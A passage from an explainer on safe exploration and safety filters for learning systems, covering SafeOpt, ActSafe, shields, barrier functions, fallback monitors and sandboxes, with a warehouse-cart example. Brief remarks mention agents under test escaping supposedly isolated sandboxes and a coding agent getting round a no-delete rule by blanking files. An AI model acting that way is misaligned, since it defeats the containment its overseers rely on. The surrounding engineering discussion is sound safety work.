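These margins follow from the friction formula with the sealed floor's coefficient of 0.3. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks. The cart could stop before the line from a speed of 1.96, but it never certifies a speed above 1.91, however many tests it makes, because near that limit the 3 centimetres allowed for measurement error use up the whole margin.

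SafeOpt gets its lower bounds from a Gaussian process, a model that gives every action, tested or not, a predicted outcome μ and a standard deviation σ. Predictions are more certain near past tests. The bounds are

$$\mu(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

and a larger β makes the algorithm more cautious.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tests only safe actions and, after a finite number of tests, finds an action within ε of the best one it can safely reach. This probability applies to the whole run, not to each test separately. Halving ε at least quadruples the proof's bound on the number of tests.

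"Safely reach" is an important restriction. If the cart shook dangerously between 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second but ran smoothly above that, SafeOpt would never try the higher speeds, because any bound that certified them as safe would also certify the dangerous range.

The proof requires the starting set to be safe. Here that set is a single speed, which the engineers might take from earlier tests or get from a mentor. The proof also assumes that measurement noise is bounded and averages to zero.

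The slope limit must also be right. Under the friction formula, a limit of 1 is generous, because on the sealed floor the margin shrinks by only 0.34 metres per extra metre per second at a speed of 1.0, and the rate doesn't reach 1 until about 2.9 metres per second. But if the wheels begin to slide above 1.0 metre per second and the margin shrinks at a rate of 2, it reaches zero at 1.24 metres per second. A cart that tries the certified speed of 1.45 then ends up 0.42 metres past the line, and it can't predict this from its calculations.

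SafeOpt also assumes a limit on how complicated the relationship between speed and margin can be. The RKHS norm measures this complexity, and SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the norm, *B*, to set the width of its confidence bounds.

Finally, SafeOpt assumes that the margin at each speed never changes. Its bounds only tighten, so the safe set never shrinks. On rough concrete, the same procedure would certify speeds up to about 2.7 metres per second. If the owners then sealed the floor and the cart kept those certificates, it would overshoot the line by nearly 0.6 metres at its top certified speed. A deployed system therefore needs a failure detector that can cancel old certificates, and it must restart from a smaller set that is safe under the new conditions.

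### Confidence bounds that the theory doesn't support

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) criticizes how engineers use SafeOpt and its descendants, a family of methods known as safe Bayesian optimization. The safety proofs require confidence bounds of a particular width, but most implementations set the width by a rule of thumb, so the guarantee no longer applies to them.

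The formula in SafeOpt's proof shows why engineers do this. At test *t*, it sets

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\,\log^{3}(t/\delta)$$

where γ measures how much *t* tests could reveal about the function. Let *B* and γ both be 1 and let δ be 5%. At the first test, β is already about 8,070, so the bounds lie 90 standard deviations either side of the prediction. If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, the cart has to allow for an error of 4.5 metres and can never leave its starting speed. With a rule of thumb of two standard deviations, it allows for 10 centimetres and makes progress, but without a proof.

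Fiedler and colleagues offer two remedies. Real-β-SafeOpt uses newer and much tighter bounds that keep the proof valid. It still needs *B*, which they consider a central obstacle in practice because nobody knows how to find a trustworthy value for a real machine. Their other algorithm, LoSBO, removes *B* from the safety calculation. It certifies actions using only the measurements, a limit on their noise and the slope limit, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified action to test. The cart's table works the same way. In Fiedler and colleagues' simulations, LoSBO stayed safe and outperformed existing methods on several types of function.

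An earlier variant, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), instead drops the slope limit and treats a setting as safe whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound is above the threshold. Engineers don't have to specify a slope, but safety then depends entirely on the width of those bounds. LoSBO's assumption seems easier to defend because an engineer can at least relate a slope limit to brakes and floors, but LoSBO still doesn't protect a cart whose slope limit is wrong.

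### Getting back again

SafeOpt may try any certified action at any time, as if each test began from the same starting point, but a robot has to travel between tests. Suppose the warehouse has a steep ramp down to a storage bay. The floor at the bottom is safe, but a loaded cart can't climb back up, so exploration ends the first time it goes down.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore adds two conditions. The system may enter a new state only if it can both reach it and return from it through safe states. To check the second condition, an algorithm works backwards from the old safe set. It lists the candidate states from which one action leads back to that set, then repeatedly adds candidates from which one action leads to a listed state, until the list stops growing. The bottom of the ramp is never added, so the cart stays out of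 the bay.

Checking a return route is harder when movement is partly random, because a wheel may slip and a route that usually leads back safely may sometimes lead over an edge. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) starts with the states that seem safe in themselves, drops those without a safe return under random movement, and then drops those without a safe way in. It does this once with pessimistic estimates and once with optimistic ones. In methods of this kind, the system moves only within the pessimistic set and uses the optimistic set to see where further tests might be useful.

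Yang and colleagues use a weaker condition. The system must always have some action that keeps it safe from then on, but that action doesn't have to lead back to where the system came from. A cart parked forever at the bottom of the ramp would meet this condition. That may be good enough in a warehouse, where someone can push the cart back up, but nobody could retrieve a rover stuck on Mars.

### Choosing tests within the limit

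A safe set adds the safety limit that information-seeking objectives lack. The system chooses the most informative test among those that are safe enough:

$$\max_{x}\ \text{IG}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(x\text{ is safe})\ge 1-\delta$$

Suppose a stop from 1.4 metres per second would yield 0.3 bits of information and is 99.9% likely to be safe, while a stop from 1.9 metres per second would yield 0.9 bits and is 95% likely to be safe. If a test must be at least 99.5% likely to be safe, the cart tests the stop from 1.4 metres per second.

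*Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, 2015) describes an algorithm that looks for the tests with the greatest uncertainty while a second model classifies regions as safe or unsafe. The paper also gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. It matters whether such a bound covers one test or the whole run, because small risks add up over many tests.

How far the safe set grows also depends on what information the algorithm collects. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) combines two kinds of test, alternating between those that locate the boundary of safety and those that identify the best safe action. An algorithm that tests only to locate the boundary keeps measuring it more precisely after the set has stopped growing, while one that tests only to find the best action can stay inside the set for a long time when a better action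 lies just outside.

Many systems don't need the largest possible safe set. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) describes an add-on for ordinary algorithms that don't account for safety. The algorithm suggests what to try next, and the add-on learns whether the suggestion is safe, exploring the safe set only when the task requires it. If the delivery schedule requires just 1.6 metres per second, the cart needs only the first two tests in the table, which certify speeds up to 1.71. It can skip the later tests, which bring it within 15 centimetres of the line.

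### From single settings to whole policies

SafeOpt works when a system has a few numbers to adjust, such as a speed. A policy that reacts to every camera image may have millions, which makes it impractical to keep an explicit list of safe policies.

Most algorithms for the constrained decision problem, in which the expected safety cost must stay within a budget, avoid this difficulty by offering a weaker guarantee. They ensure safety only once training has converged, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Primal-dual algorithms, a common type, penalize safety cost and increase the penalty weight whenever the policy exceeds the budget. If the weight starts at zero, training does nothing to discourage unsafe behavior until the policy has already exceeded the budget.

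#### ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) enforces the budget during learning. The algorithm learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions and tracks every version of the model that still fits the data. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within budget under the worst of these versions. For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task and runs the safe policy expected to visit the situations where the model is most uncertain. It then pursues reward under the same limit.

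Under assumptions similar to SafeOpt's, As and colleagues prove that every episode stays within the expected budget with probability at least 1 − δ. They also bound the number of episodes the algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy. Doubling the episode length raises this bound at least 64-fold, so it is better read as a proof that learning ends than as a practical estimate.

On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did incur safety costs, as did an older exploration algorithm without a safety limit. ActSafe's caution, however, left it with a lower final reward than either.

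For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. A network with random starting weights can't certify that any action is safe, so the robot first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than the methods it was compared with, though it did so once in a task with rare rewards. The cart could collect this initial data in a fenced-off hall, but not around the workers it is supposed to protect.

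#### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues object to the separate exploration phase because during it the system learns a policy unrelated to its job and may perform arbitrarily badly. Their algorithm, SOOPER, instead starts with a safe but overly cautious policy, which engineers can train in a simulator or on old data.

At each step, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the rest of the episode would cost if it took the proposed action and then followed the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget *d*, it takes the action:

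$$c_{\text{so far}}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Here *Q* is the pessimistic estimate and γ is the discount factor. Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 10, and the cart has used 4. If the proposed action could lead to 5 more, the total is 9 and the cart goes ahead. If it could lead to 7 more, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over, much as a safety filter would replace the action.

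SOOPER trains its new policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy receives the reward the cautious one would be expected to earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations makes exploration part of the same objective. Wendl and colleagues prove that the reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

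SOOPER stayed within budget on all five simulated tasks, in which the surroundings behaved differently from those used to train the cautious policy. It was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. Averaged over five training runs, it earned about twice the cautious policy's reward, and the car met its safety limit throughout.

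The proof depends on the cautious policy being safe in the real world. If engineers train it in a simulator, they also have to state how wrong the simulator might be. For the cart, that margin of error must cover a floor with half the expected grip. Otherwise the cart would switch to a cautious policy that also brakes too late.

#### Checking many possible worlds

Finding the worst model among infinitely many plausible ones is usually intractable, so these algorithms approximate it. Vignola and colleagues argue that the approximations either lose the guarantee or make the system too cautious. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of plausible models at random and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget on each one.

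This works if at least one of the models is close to the truth, and the reduced budget covers the remaining gap. If each draw has a chance *p* of being close, the number of draws *M* must satisfy

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)}$$

for the chance of missing altogether to be at most δ. With *p* at 1% and δ at 5%, 299 draws are enough. With *p* at one in a million, it takes about 3 million. The lower bound that Vignola and colleagues prove for *p* shrinks exponentially as the number of quantities describing the state grows. They acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large, and report that far fewer draws produced safe policies in practice.

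SBSRL also requires each episode to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, instead of adding an exploration bonus to the reward. This requirement has no effect if the highest-reward policy already meets it. If no safe policy can meet it, the system has little left to learn within its safety limits, and exploration stops.

On the pendulum and pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within its safety limit in every round of learning, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. Vignola and colleagues then ran SBSRL on a race car at 60 decisions a second, starting from recorded drives. Over three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy without exceeding its safety limit. It used an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.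 The safety measure was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so any limit above zero would permit a light bump.

The proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all limit the expected total cost, so one episode can still go badly wrong while the average stays within budget. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave limits on individual states to future work. They also assume that somebody resets the system between episodes. A cart on a ten-hour shift has no such resets, so it has to get out of any bad position by itself.

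### Cheaper calculations

The time needed for the standard Gaussian process calculation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, divides the world into a grid and stores a few running totals for each cell. A new measurement changes only the totals of neighbouring cells, so the time per update does not grow with the number of measurements.

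The error bound for each cell has two parts:

$$L\lambda+\text{(a noise term that shrinks with more data)}$$

Here *L* is the slope limit and λ is the distance within which measurements count as nearby. The first part is the error from averaging over places that differ, and more data doesn't reduce it. If the cart averaged over speeds within 0.1 metres per second, with a slope limit of 1, its margin would stay uncertain by 10 centimetres however many tests it ran. The method needs no bound on the RKHS norm, which removes one of the obstacles Fiedler and colleagues identified, but it does require exact knowledge of where each action will take the system.

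Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation, on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. The algorithm explored in 0.79 seconds and visited no unsafe cells, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and visited one. The algorithm's policy earned an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for the other method.

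Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe cells against the rival method's 674, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, and a sixth of them are unsafe. The 1,979 can't be a count of distinct safe cells on that grid, so their claim of nearly three times as many needs an explanation. Their method's speed advantage doesn't depend on this count. The algorithm used the same slope limit on Mars as on a randomly generated grid, and they report no check that the Martian terrain obeyed it. The rival method's confidence bounds used a constant of 4.1, the type of shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues criticize, so its one violation isn't evidence against the theory of Gaussian processes. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands more cautiously and needs more measurements, which is a disadvantage when each measurement requires a physical stop.

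### Where exploration has to stop

A larger safe zone lets the system collect data in more places, the data make its model more accurate, and a more accurate model lets it certify a larger zone. Yang and colleagues asked where this cycle ends. Their model lists the states that might follow each combination of state and action. A combination belongs to the safe zone only if every listed state satisfies the constraint and has at least one action that forms another combination in the zone. Longer lists therefore make the zone smaller.

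Inside the zone, the system can try everything and reduce each list of possible next states to the one that follows. To enlarge the zone, it has to shorten the lists outside it, where it has no data. Yang and colleagues prove that this is possible only if observations inside the zone give information about what happens outside it, which is why methods of this kind assume a slope limit or something similar. Their algorithm removes every possible next state that would require too abrupt a change from what the system has observed. It then recomputes the zone and repeats until neither the zone nor the model changes, a point they call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

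The final zone can be much smaller than the true one, because the remaining uncertainty may lie entirely in places that the system can't safely visit. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues simulated an object that the system pushes left or right, with whole-number positions and speeds. The true slope limit of this system is 1.73, and they tried the algorithm with higher values:

| Slope limit assumed | Rounds before exploration ended | Share of the true safe zone found |
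|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the limit by 10% added two rounds, but overestimating it by 16% ended exploration almost at once. The whole-number grid probably contributes to this abrupt change, since the nearest untried combination is always a full step away. The cart would have a similar problem if it could change its speed only in steps of 0.1 metres per second. Starting from 1.0, it would reach 1.8 with a slope limit of 1 and 1.6 with a limit of 2. With a limit of 5 it would never leave 1.0, because one step could use up 0.5 metres of margin and it has only 0.45.

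Initial knowledge mattered just as much. When the algorithm began with an exact model of a small area around the resting position, it found the whole zone, but without that model it found only 0.04%. The amount of uncertainty elsewhere had little effect on the result. Making the initial lists cover a radius of 10 instead of 1 raised the number of rounds from 3 to 11, but the algorithm still found everything. On a simulated pendulum, the algorithm found only about half the true zone, even with its standard settings. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether safe exploration could have gone further there, because computing the best possible model exactly would take too long and their approximation may keep possibilities that the data already rule out.

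When the true slope limit is unknown, they recommend starting with a value that is too high and lowering it until exploration reaches useful speeds, without going below the true value. That last condition is hard to check. If the margins of two stops differ by more than the limit allows, the limit is too low. Even if none do, the margin could still drop sharply at a speed the cart hasn't tried. The pressure to deliver parcels also encourages the engineers to lower the limit, because each reduction certifies more speeds as safe. They therefore need to base their slope limit on something other than the cart's own successful stops, such as the physics of the brakes or tests to failure on an empty floor.

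## Blocking unsafe actions and undoing mistakes

Even with a trustworthy slope limit, engineers still have to make the cart obey it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list the guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model of the surroundings as "none intrinsic". Engineers therefore often put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. It checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones before they take effect. Three kinds are common:

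| Filter | What engineers supply | What the filter checks | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | a formal rule and a simplified model of the surroundings | whether the action could lead to a breach of the rule | a list of allowed actions, or a replacement |
| Control barrier function | a measure of the safety margin and a model of motion | whether enough of the margin would remain after the action | the closest action that passes |
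| Predictive filter | a model of motion and a backup manoeuvre | whether a safe stop would still be reachable after the action | the proposed action, or the backup |

### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates shields with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A policy learns when to open and close the inlet valve to save energy. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

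An algorithm turns the rule and a coarse model of the tank into a game. One player controls the valve, and the other controls the flow and tries to get the rule broken. The algorithm finds every state from which the first player can always prevent this, and the shield allows only actions that lead to those states. The shield won't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow could fill it. A simpler device that closed the valve only once the tank was full would act too late.

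A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the policy's choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a policy that has finished training. In both cases, the guarantee holds only under the conditions included in the model. If a new pump raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, which could add 9 litres and flood the room.

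Newer shields can work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action *a* in state *s* as

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_{\min}(s')$$

where *p*ₘᵢₙ(*s*′) is the lowest chance of an accident that any policy could achieve from the next state *s*′. Suppose that if the cart keeps going, there is a 20% chance that someone steps out, after which even the best braking leaves a 30% chance of a collision. Otherwise the chance of a collision is 1%. The risk is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 6.8%, so a shield with a threshold of 5% blocks the action. If no action is below the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

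The threshold applies to each action separately, so small risks can still add up over many actions.

Pranger and Könighofer report that researchers have studied shields thoroughly but seldom used them, partly because writing the model takes specialist skills. Their software connects shields to standard training tools, but someone still has to write the model.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, *B*, measures how much room a system has left, and it is positive in safe states. At each step, the filter requires

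$$B(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,B(s_t)$$

where α is the largest share of the margin that the system may use up in one step. If the margin is 0.5 metres and α is 0.2, the next margin must be at least 0.4 metres. The one after that must be at least 0.32, and after ten steps at least 5 centimetres must remain. The lower limit keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe. A smaller α makes the filter step in earlier. Of all the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed.

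The cart can't simply use its distance from a pallet as the margin, because at 2 metres per second it needs 0.68 metres to stop on the sealed floor. A better margin subtracts the stopping distance:

$$B=d-\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the pallet, *v* is the speed, μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.18 metres from the pallet, the margin is 0.5 metres. If the cart makes ten decisions a second, keeping its speed would cut the margin to 0.3 metres by the next decision. The filter instead applies the brakes at about half their full force, which leaves 0.4 metres. But if the filter still used the friction coefficient of rough concrete, it would calculate a margin of 0.34 metres when the cart had none left.

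#### A test with an open bag of sweets

It is much harder to write a formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, used images labelled as failures or non-failures to train a filter for a robot arm. The arm had to lift a bag of Skittles, using a policy that had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They ran 60 trials with each filter, 20 from each of three starting arrangements:

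| Filter | Spilled | Didn't lift the bag | Lifted it without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a cautious policy near the limit | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function with an abrupt margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function with a smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The margin was abrupt because the classifier had learned only to separate failures from non-failures. Its output hardly changed until the point of failure and then jumped, so the filter couldn't compare the risks of different movements early enough to make a small correction. Penalizing steep changes during training made the margin smoother without extra labels.

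All three filters prevented every spill. However, a filter that allowed spills in 5% of such trials would have about a 5% chance of allowing none in 60. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a formal guarantee because they rely on learned models.

A barrier filter can also correct a human driver. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a test in which a driver tried to race a vehicle around an oval track. The filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) and slowed the vehicle before a turn. The vehicle stayed on the track.

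### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks each proposed action by simulation, so it doesn't need a formula for the margin. Engineers give it a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and a set of states in which the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in an empty aisle. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step, followed by the backup. If the simulated path is safe and ends in that set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it runs the backup, which it already checked from the current position before allowing the previous action.

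On the same approach to the pallet, one more step at 2 metres per second covers 0.2 metres and full braking covers another 0.68. The filter therefore allows the step if the cart is at least 0.88 metres from the pallet. The cart keeps its speed at 1.18 and 0.98 metres, brakes at 0.78, and stops 0.1 metres short of it. The barrier function would have started braking earlier and more gently.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that filters of this kind can be too cautious because they test the backup instead of the policy's own plan. Suppose the cart is about to turn into a side aisle just before the pallet. Model Predictive Shielding, one of the filters they review, considers only what would happen if the cart braked after the next step, so it stops the cart even if the turn would have avoided the pallet.

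Another filter, gatekeeper, also tries later switching times. If the cart could complete the turn and then brake safely in the side aisle, gatekeeper lets it continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does. Gatekeeper searches only a limited time ahead, and it has to predict what the policy will do during that time.

### Hazards missing from the filter

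*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a filter's guarantee is limited by its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its safe set. The robot arm's filter learned only about spills, so it can't be relied on to stop the arm from crushing the sweets. Similarly, a rule that forbids a coding agent from deleting files doesn't prevent it from overwriting them with blank ones.

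Engineers can add a hazard to the filter once they know about it. For hazards they haven't thought of, they need other protection, such as a way to take control from the policy when conditions look unfamiliar.

### Switching to a fallback policy

A fallback policy is a simpler, trusted policy that takes over when a monitor loses confidence in the learned one. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) was an early test of this idea, using video streaming. A video player has to choose a resolution for every few seconds of video, and a bad choice blurs the picture or stalls playback. A learned policy called Pensieve beat a simple rule called Buffer-Based on networks like those in its training data, but on other networks it usually lost to that rule and sometimes did worse than random choice.

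Rotman and colleagues built three versions of the player, each with a monitor that could switch it to the simple rule. The first monitor compared recent network speeds with those in the training data. The second measured disagreement among five separately trained policies, and the third among five estimates of future reward. They set the monitors' thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar networks, where each did better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone. They then tested 30 mismatched pairs of training and test networks.

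Each of the three monitors improved Pensieve's worst, average and median results. The monitor that compares network speeds had the best average and the best worst case, while the one that measures disagreement among reward estimates had the highest single result. The one that measures disagreement among policies did much worse, with an average below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that good policies can disagree even on familiar networks, so the threshold has to be lenient and the monitor misses unfamiliar networks.

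The network-speed monitor switched only after three unfamiliar readings in a row, which takes about 12 seconds of video. A viewer can tolerate that delay, but it would be more dangerous for a cart. Even with ten readings a second, a cart moving at 2 metres per second would travel 60 centimetres before its monitor switched.

Some newer designs switch to a cautious policy when they predict harm, rather than when a situation is unfamiliar. SOOPER switches when the predicted harm would exceed a set limit, and the filter in the Skittles test switched when its estimated safety margin was nearly gone. But the cautious policy in that test had learned only to avoid spills, so the robot often left the bag on the table. Inaction can also be dangerous, for example if a cart stops in front of a fire exit.

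### Trying an action where it does no harm

A robot can test its actions in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will change after each movement. This can be too slow to do before every action. In the Skittles experiment, evaluating 10 candidate movements took 41 milliseconds and evaluating 30 took 115 milliseconds. Evaluating 50 required more memory than a 48-gigabyte graphics processor has.

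Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore trained their filter inside the world model to estimate a movement's safety directly, without simulating it first. The filter could then assess 7,600 movements in about 10 milliseconds. However, mistakes in the world model can carry over into those estimates.

A software agent can try out commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system where they should not affect anything outside it. A coding agent might change copies of a program and its database, run the tests, and submit only the finished change for review. But the copy may differ from the original in ways that matter. A command that reorganizes a test table of a thousand rows in a second could lock a real table of a hundred million rows for hours.

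Isolation can also fail. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems from environments thought to be isolated.

### Undoing changes to software

When an agent works on a real system, engineers can save a snapshot, a copy of the system's state that they can restore later. Restoring it erases every change made since then, not just the agent's mistakes. If an agent corrupts a price list at 9:05 and nobody notices until 11:00, restoring the 9:00 snapshot deletes two hours of customers' orders.

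A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. To record a move of ten boxes between warehouses, an agent subtracts ten from one stock list and adds ten to the other. If the second step fails, the database cancels the first. Once the transaction is complete, though, the agent can only compensate with another change, such as refunding a mistaken charge.

Some effects can't be undone. An agent can't make someone forget a message they have read, or make a leaked password secret again. Engineers can sometimes add a delay in which an action can still be cancelled, for instance by holding every outgoing email for ten minutes. They can also have the agent leave the irreversible step until last, so that tests have more chance to reveal a mistake first. These measures depend on the failure detector catching the mistake in time.

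Restoring a program also doesn't repair physical damage. The warehouse can undo a bad braking update, but the shelf the cart hit is still broken.

### Getting a robot back to its starting point

Robots can lower the risk of getting stuck by running only those tests that they are likely to be able to recover from. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, present an algorithm that learns to predict how a system moves, how likely it is to be safe at each moment, and how likely a run is to end where a reset is possible. It tries a control setting θ for a time *T* only if

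$$\hat s(\theta,t)-\beta_s\,\sigma(\theta,t)\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }t\le T$$

$$\hat r(\theta,T)-\beta_r\,\sigma(\theta,T)\ge 1-\xi$$

Here *ŝ* and *r̂* are the predicted probabilities of safety and of a possible reset, σ measures the uncertainty of the predictions, and the two β terms set how cautious the algorithm is. ε and ξ are the permitted risks. Suppose the cart predicts a 97% chance that a test run will end where a reset is possible, and subtracts 4 percentage points for uncertainty. The lower bound is then 93%, so the cart skips the run if at least 95% is required. Among the runs that meet both conditions, the algorithm chooses the one it is most uncertain about.

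Like SafeOpt, the algorithm needs at least one setting that engineers already know is safe. It also needs one from which they know the system can be reset. Its safety condition applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the algorithm only on a simulated system that moves in two dimensions.

The algorithm learns where a reset is possible, but not how to carry one out. The reset options depend on the machine. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. Drones and driving robots are usually easier to reset, at least during training.

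A robot can also learn to reset itself, by training one policy to do the job and a second to return to the start. It then stops an attempt when its estimated chance of getting back falls too low. This saves people from repositioning the robot after every attempt, but the robot may have to fail at some returns before it can estimate that chance well. Returning to the start also doesn't undo changes to the robot's surroundings, such as parcels it knocked over.

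### How filters affect learning

When a filter blocks an action, the system doesn't learn what the action would have done. If a filter keeps the cart below 1 metre per second, the cart collects no data on stopping from higher speeds, so it can't discover that the limit is too strict.

A filter's own training data can have similar gaps. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues trained one version of their filter only on the movements of a cautious policy, so its data included few of the task movements it later had to judge. When the robot attempted a scripted unsafe lift, this version allowed erratic movements, and the robot spilled in 20% of trials. Equal amounts of practice with a task-oriented policy, inside the world model where spills do no damage, made the filter safer.

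Designers also have to decide what a policy should learn when the filter replaces its action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the unsafe proposal, though the final policy may still make it. They also consider giving the proposal the reward that the replacement earned, but then training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. Either way, the filter has to stay in place after training.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured how much a policy can come to depend on its filter. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using a barrier filter, a penalty for unsafe proposals, both or neither. They then tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts:

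| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with it did worse than the policy trained without it, probably because it had relied on the filter to steer it around obstacles.

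The penalty helps because it also applies when the filter prevents a collision. One part grows with how far the proposed velocity breaks the barrier condition. The other depends on the difference between the proposed velocity, *v*ₚ, and the corrected one, *v*_c:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_p-v_c\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1$$

This penalty is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. The parameter σ sets how large a correction has to be before the penalty becomes severe.

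The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty failed in about one run in 14 without the filter, compared with one in 100 with it. Yang, Werner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the combined method allows safe deployment without a filter. Most of the improvement without a filter seems to come from the penalty, since adding the filter during training raised success by less than a percentage point. When random disturbances affected the robot's movement, adding it raised success more, from 87.6% to 91.7%. The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster.

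They then ran a humanoid robot without a filter. It climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained without the method stumbled. Noisy position estimates and limited computing power make it hard to run a filter on a humanoid, so a policy that has learned to act more safely on its own is useful. There is less reason to remove the filter from a cart with reliable brakes and a ceiling camera.

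## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A safety filter blocks only the hazards that its designers described. If the cart reaches an aisle covered in spilled packing beads, its filter may have no rule for them, but a supervisor would know to send it another way. Asking for help can also resolve the Heaven or Hell problem, in which a learner can't tell whether an untried action is good or disastrous.

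The difficulty is knowing when to ask for help. A cart may hurt someone if it never asks, but it saves nobody any work if it asks before every stop.

### Learning only from a mentor

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that meets one situation after another. At each step it either acts by itself or asks a mentor, a person or trusted system that shows what it would do. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and regret is the difference between the product of the mentor's payoffs and the product of the agent's:

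$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here *x* is the situation at step *t*, *y* is the agent's action, π^m is the mentor's policy, and μ is the payoff. If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through a year without an accident and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04.

The agent never observes the payoffs. For example, a cart that stops just short of a worker can record that nothing happened, but not how likely an accident was. The agent's only feedback is what the mentor does when the agent asks for help.

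Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of steps grows. The regret goal covers the total risk, not the average per step.

### Why rare questions can fail

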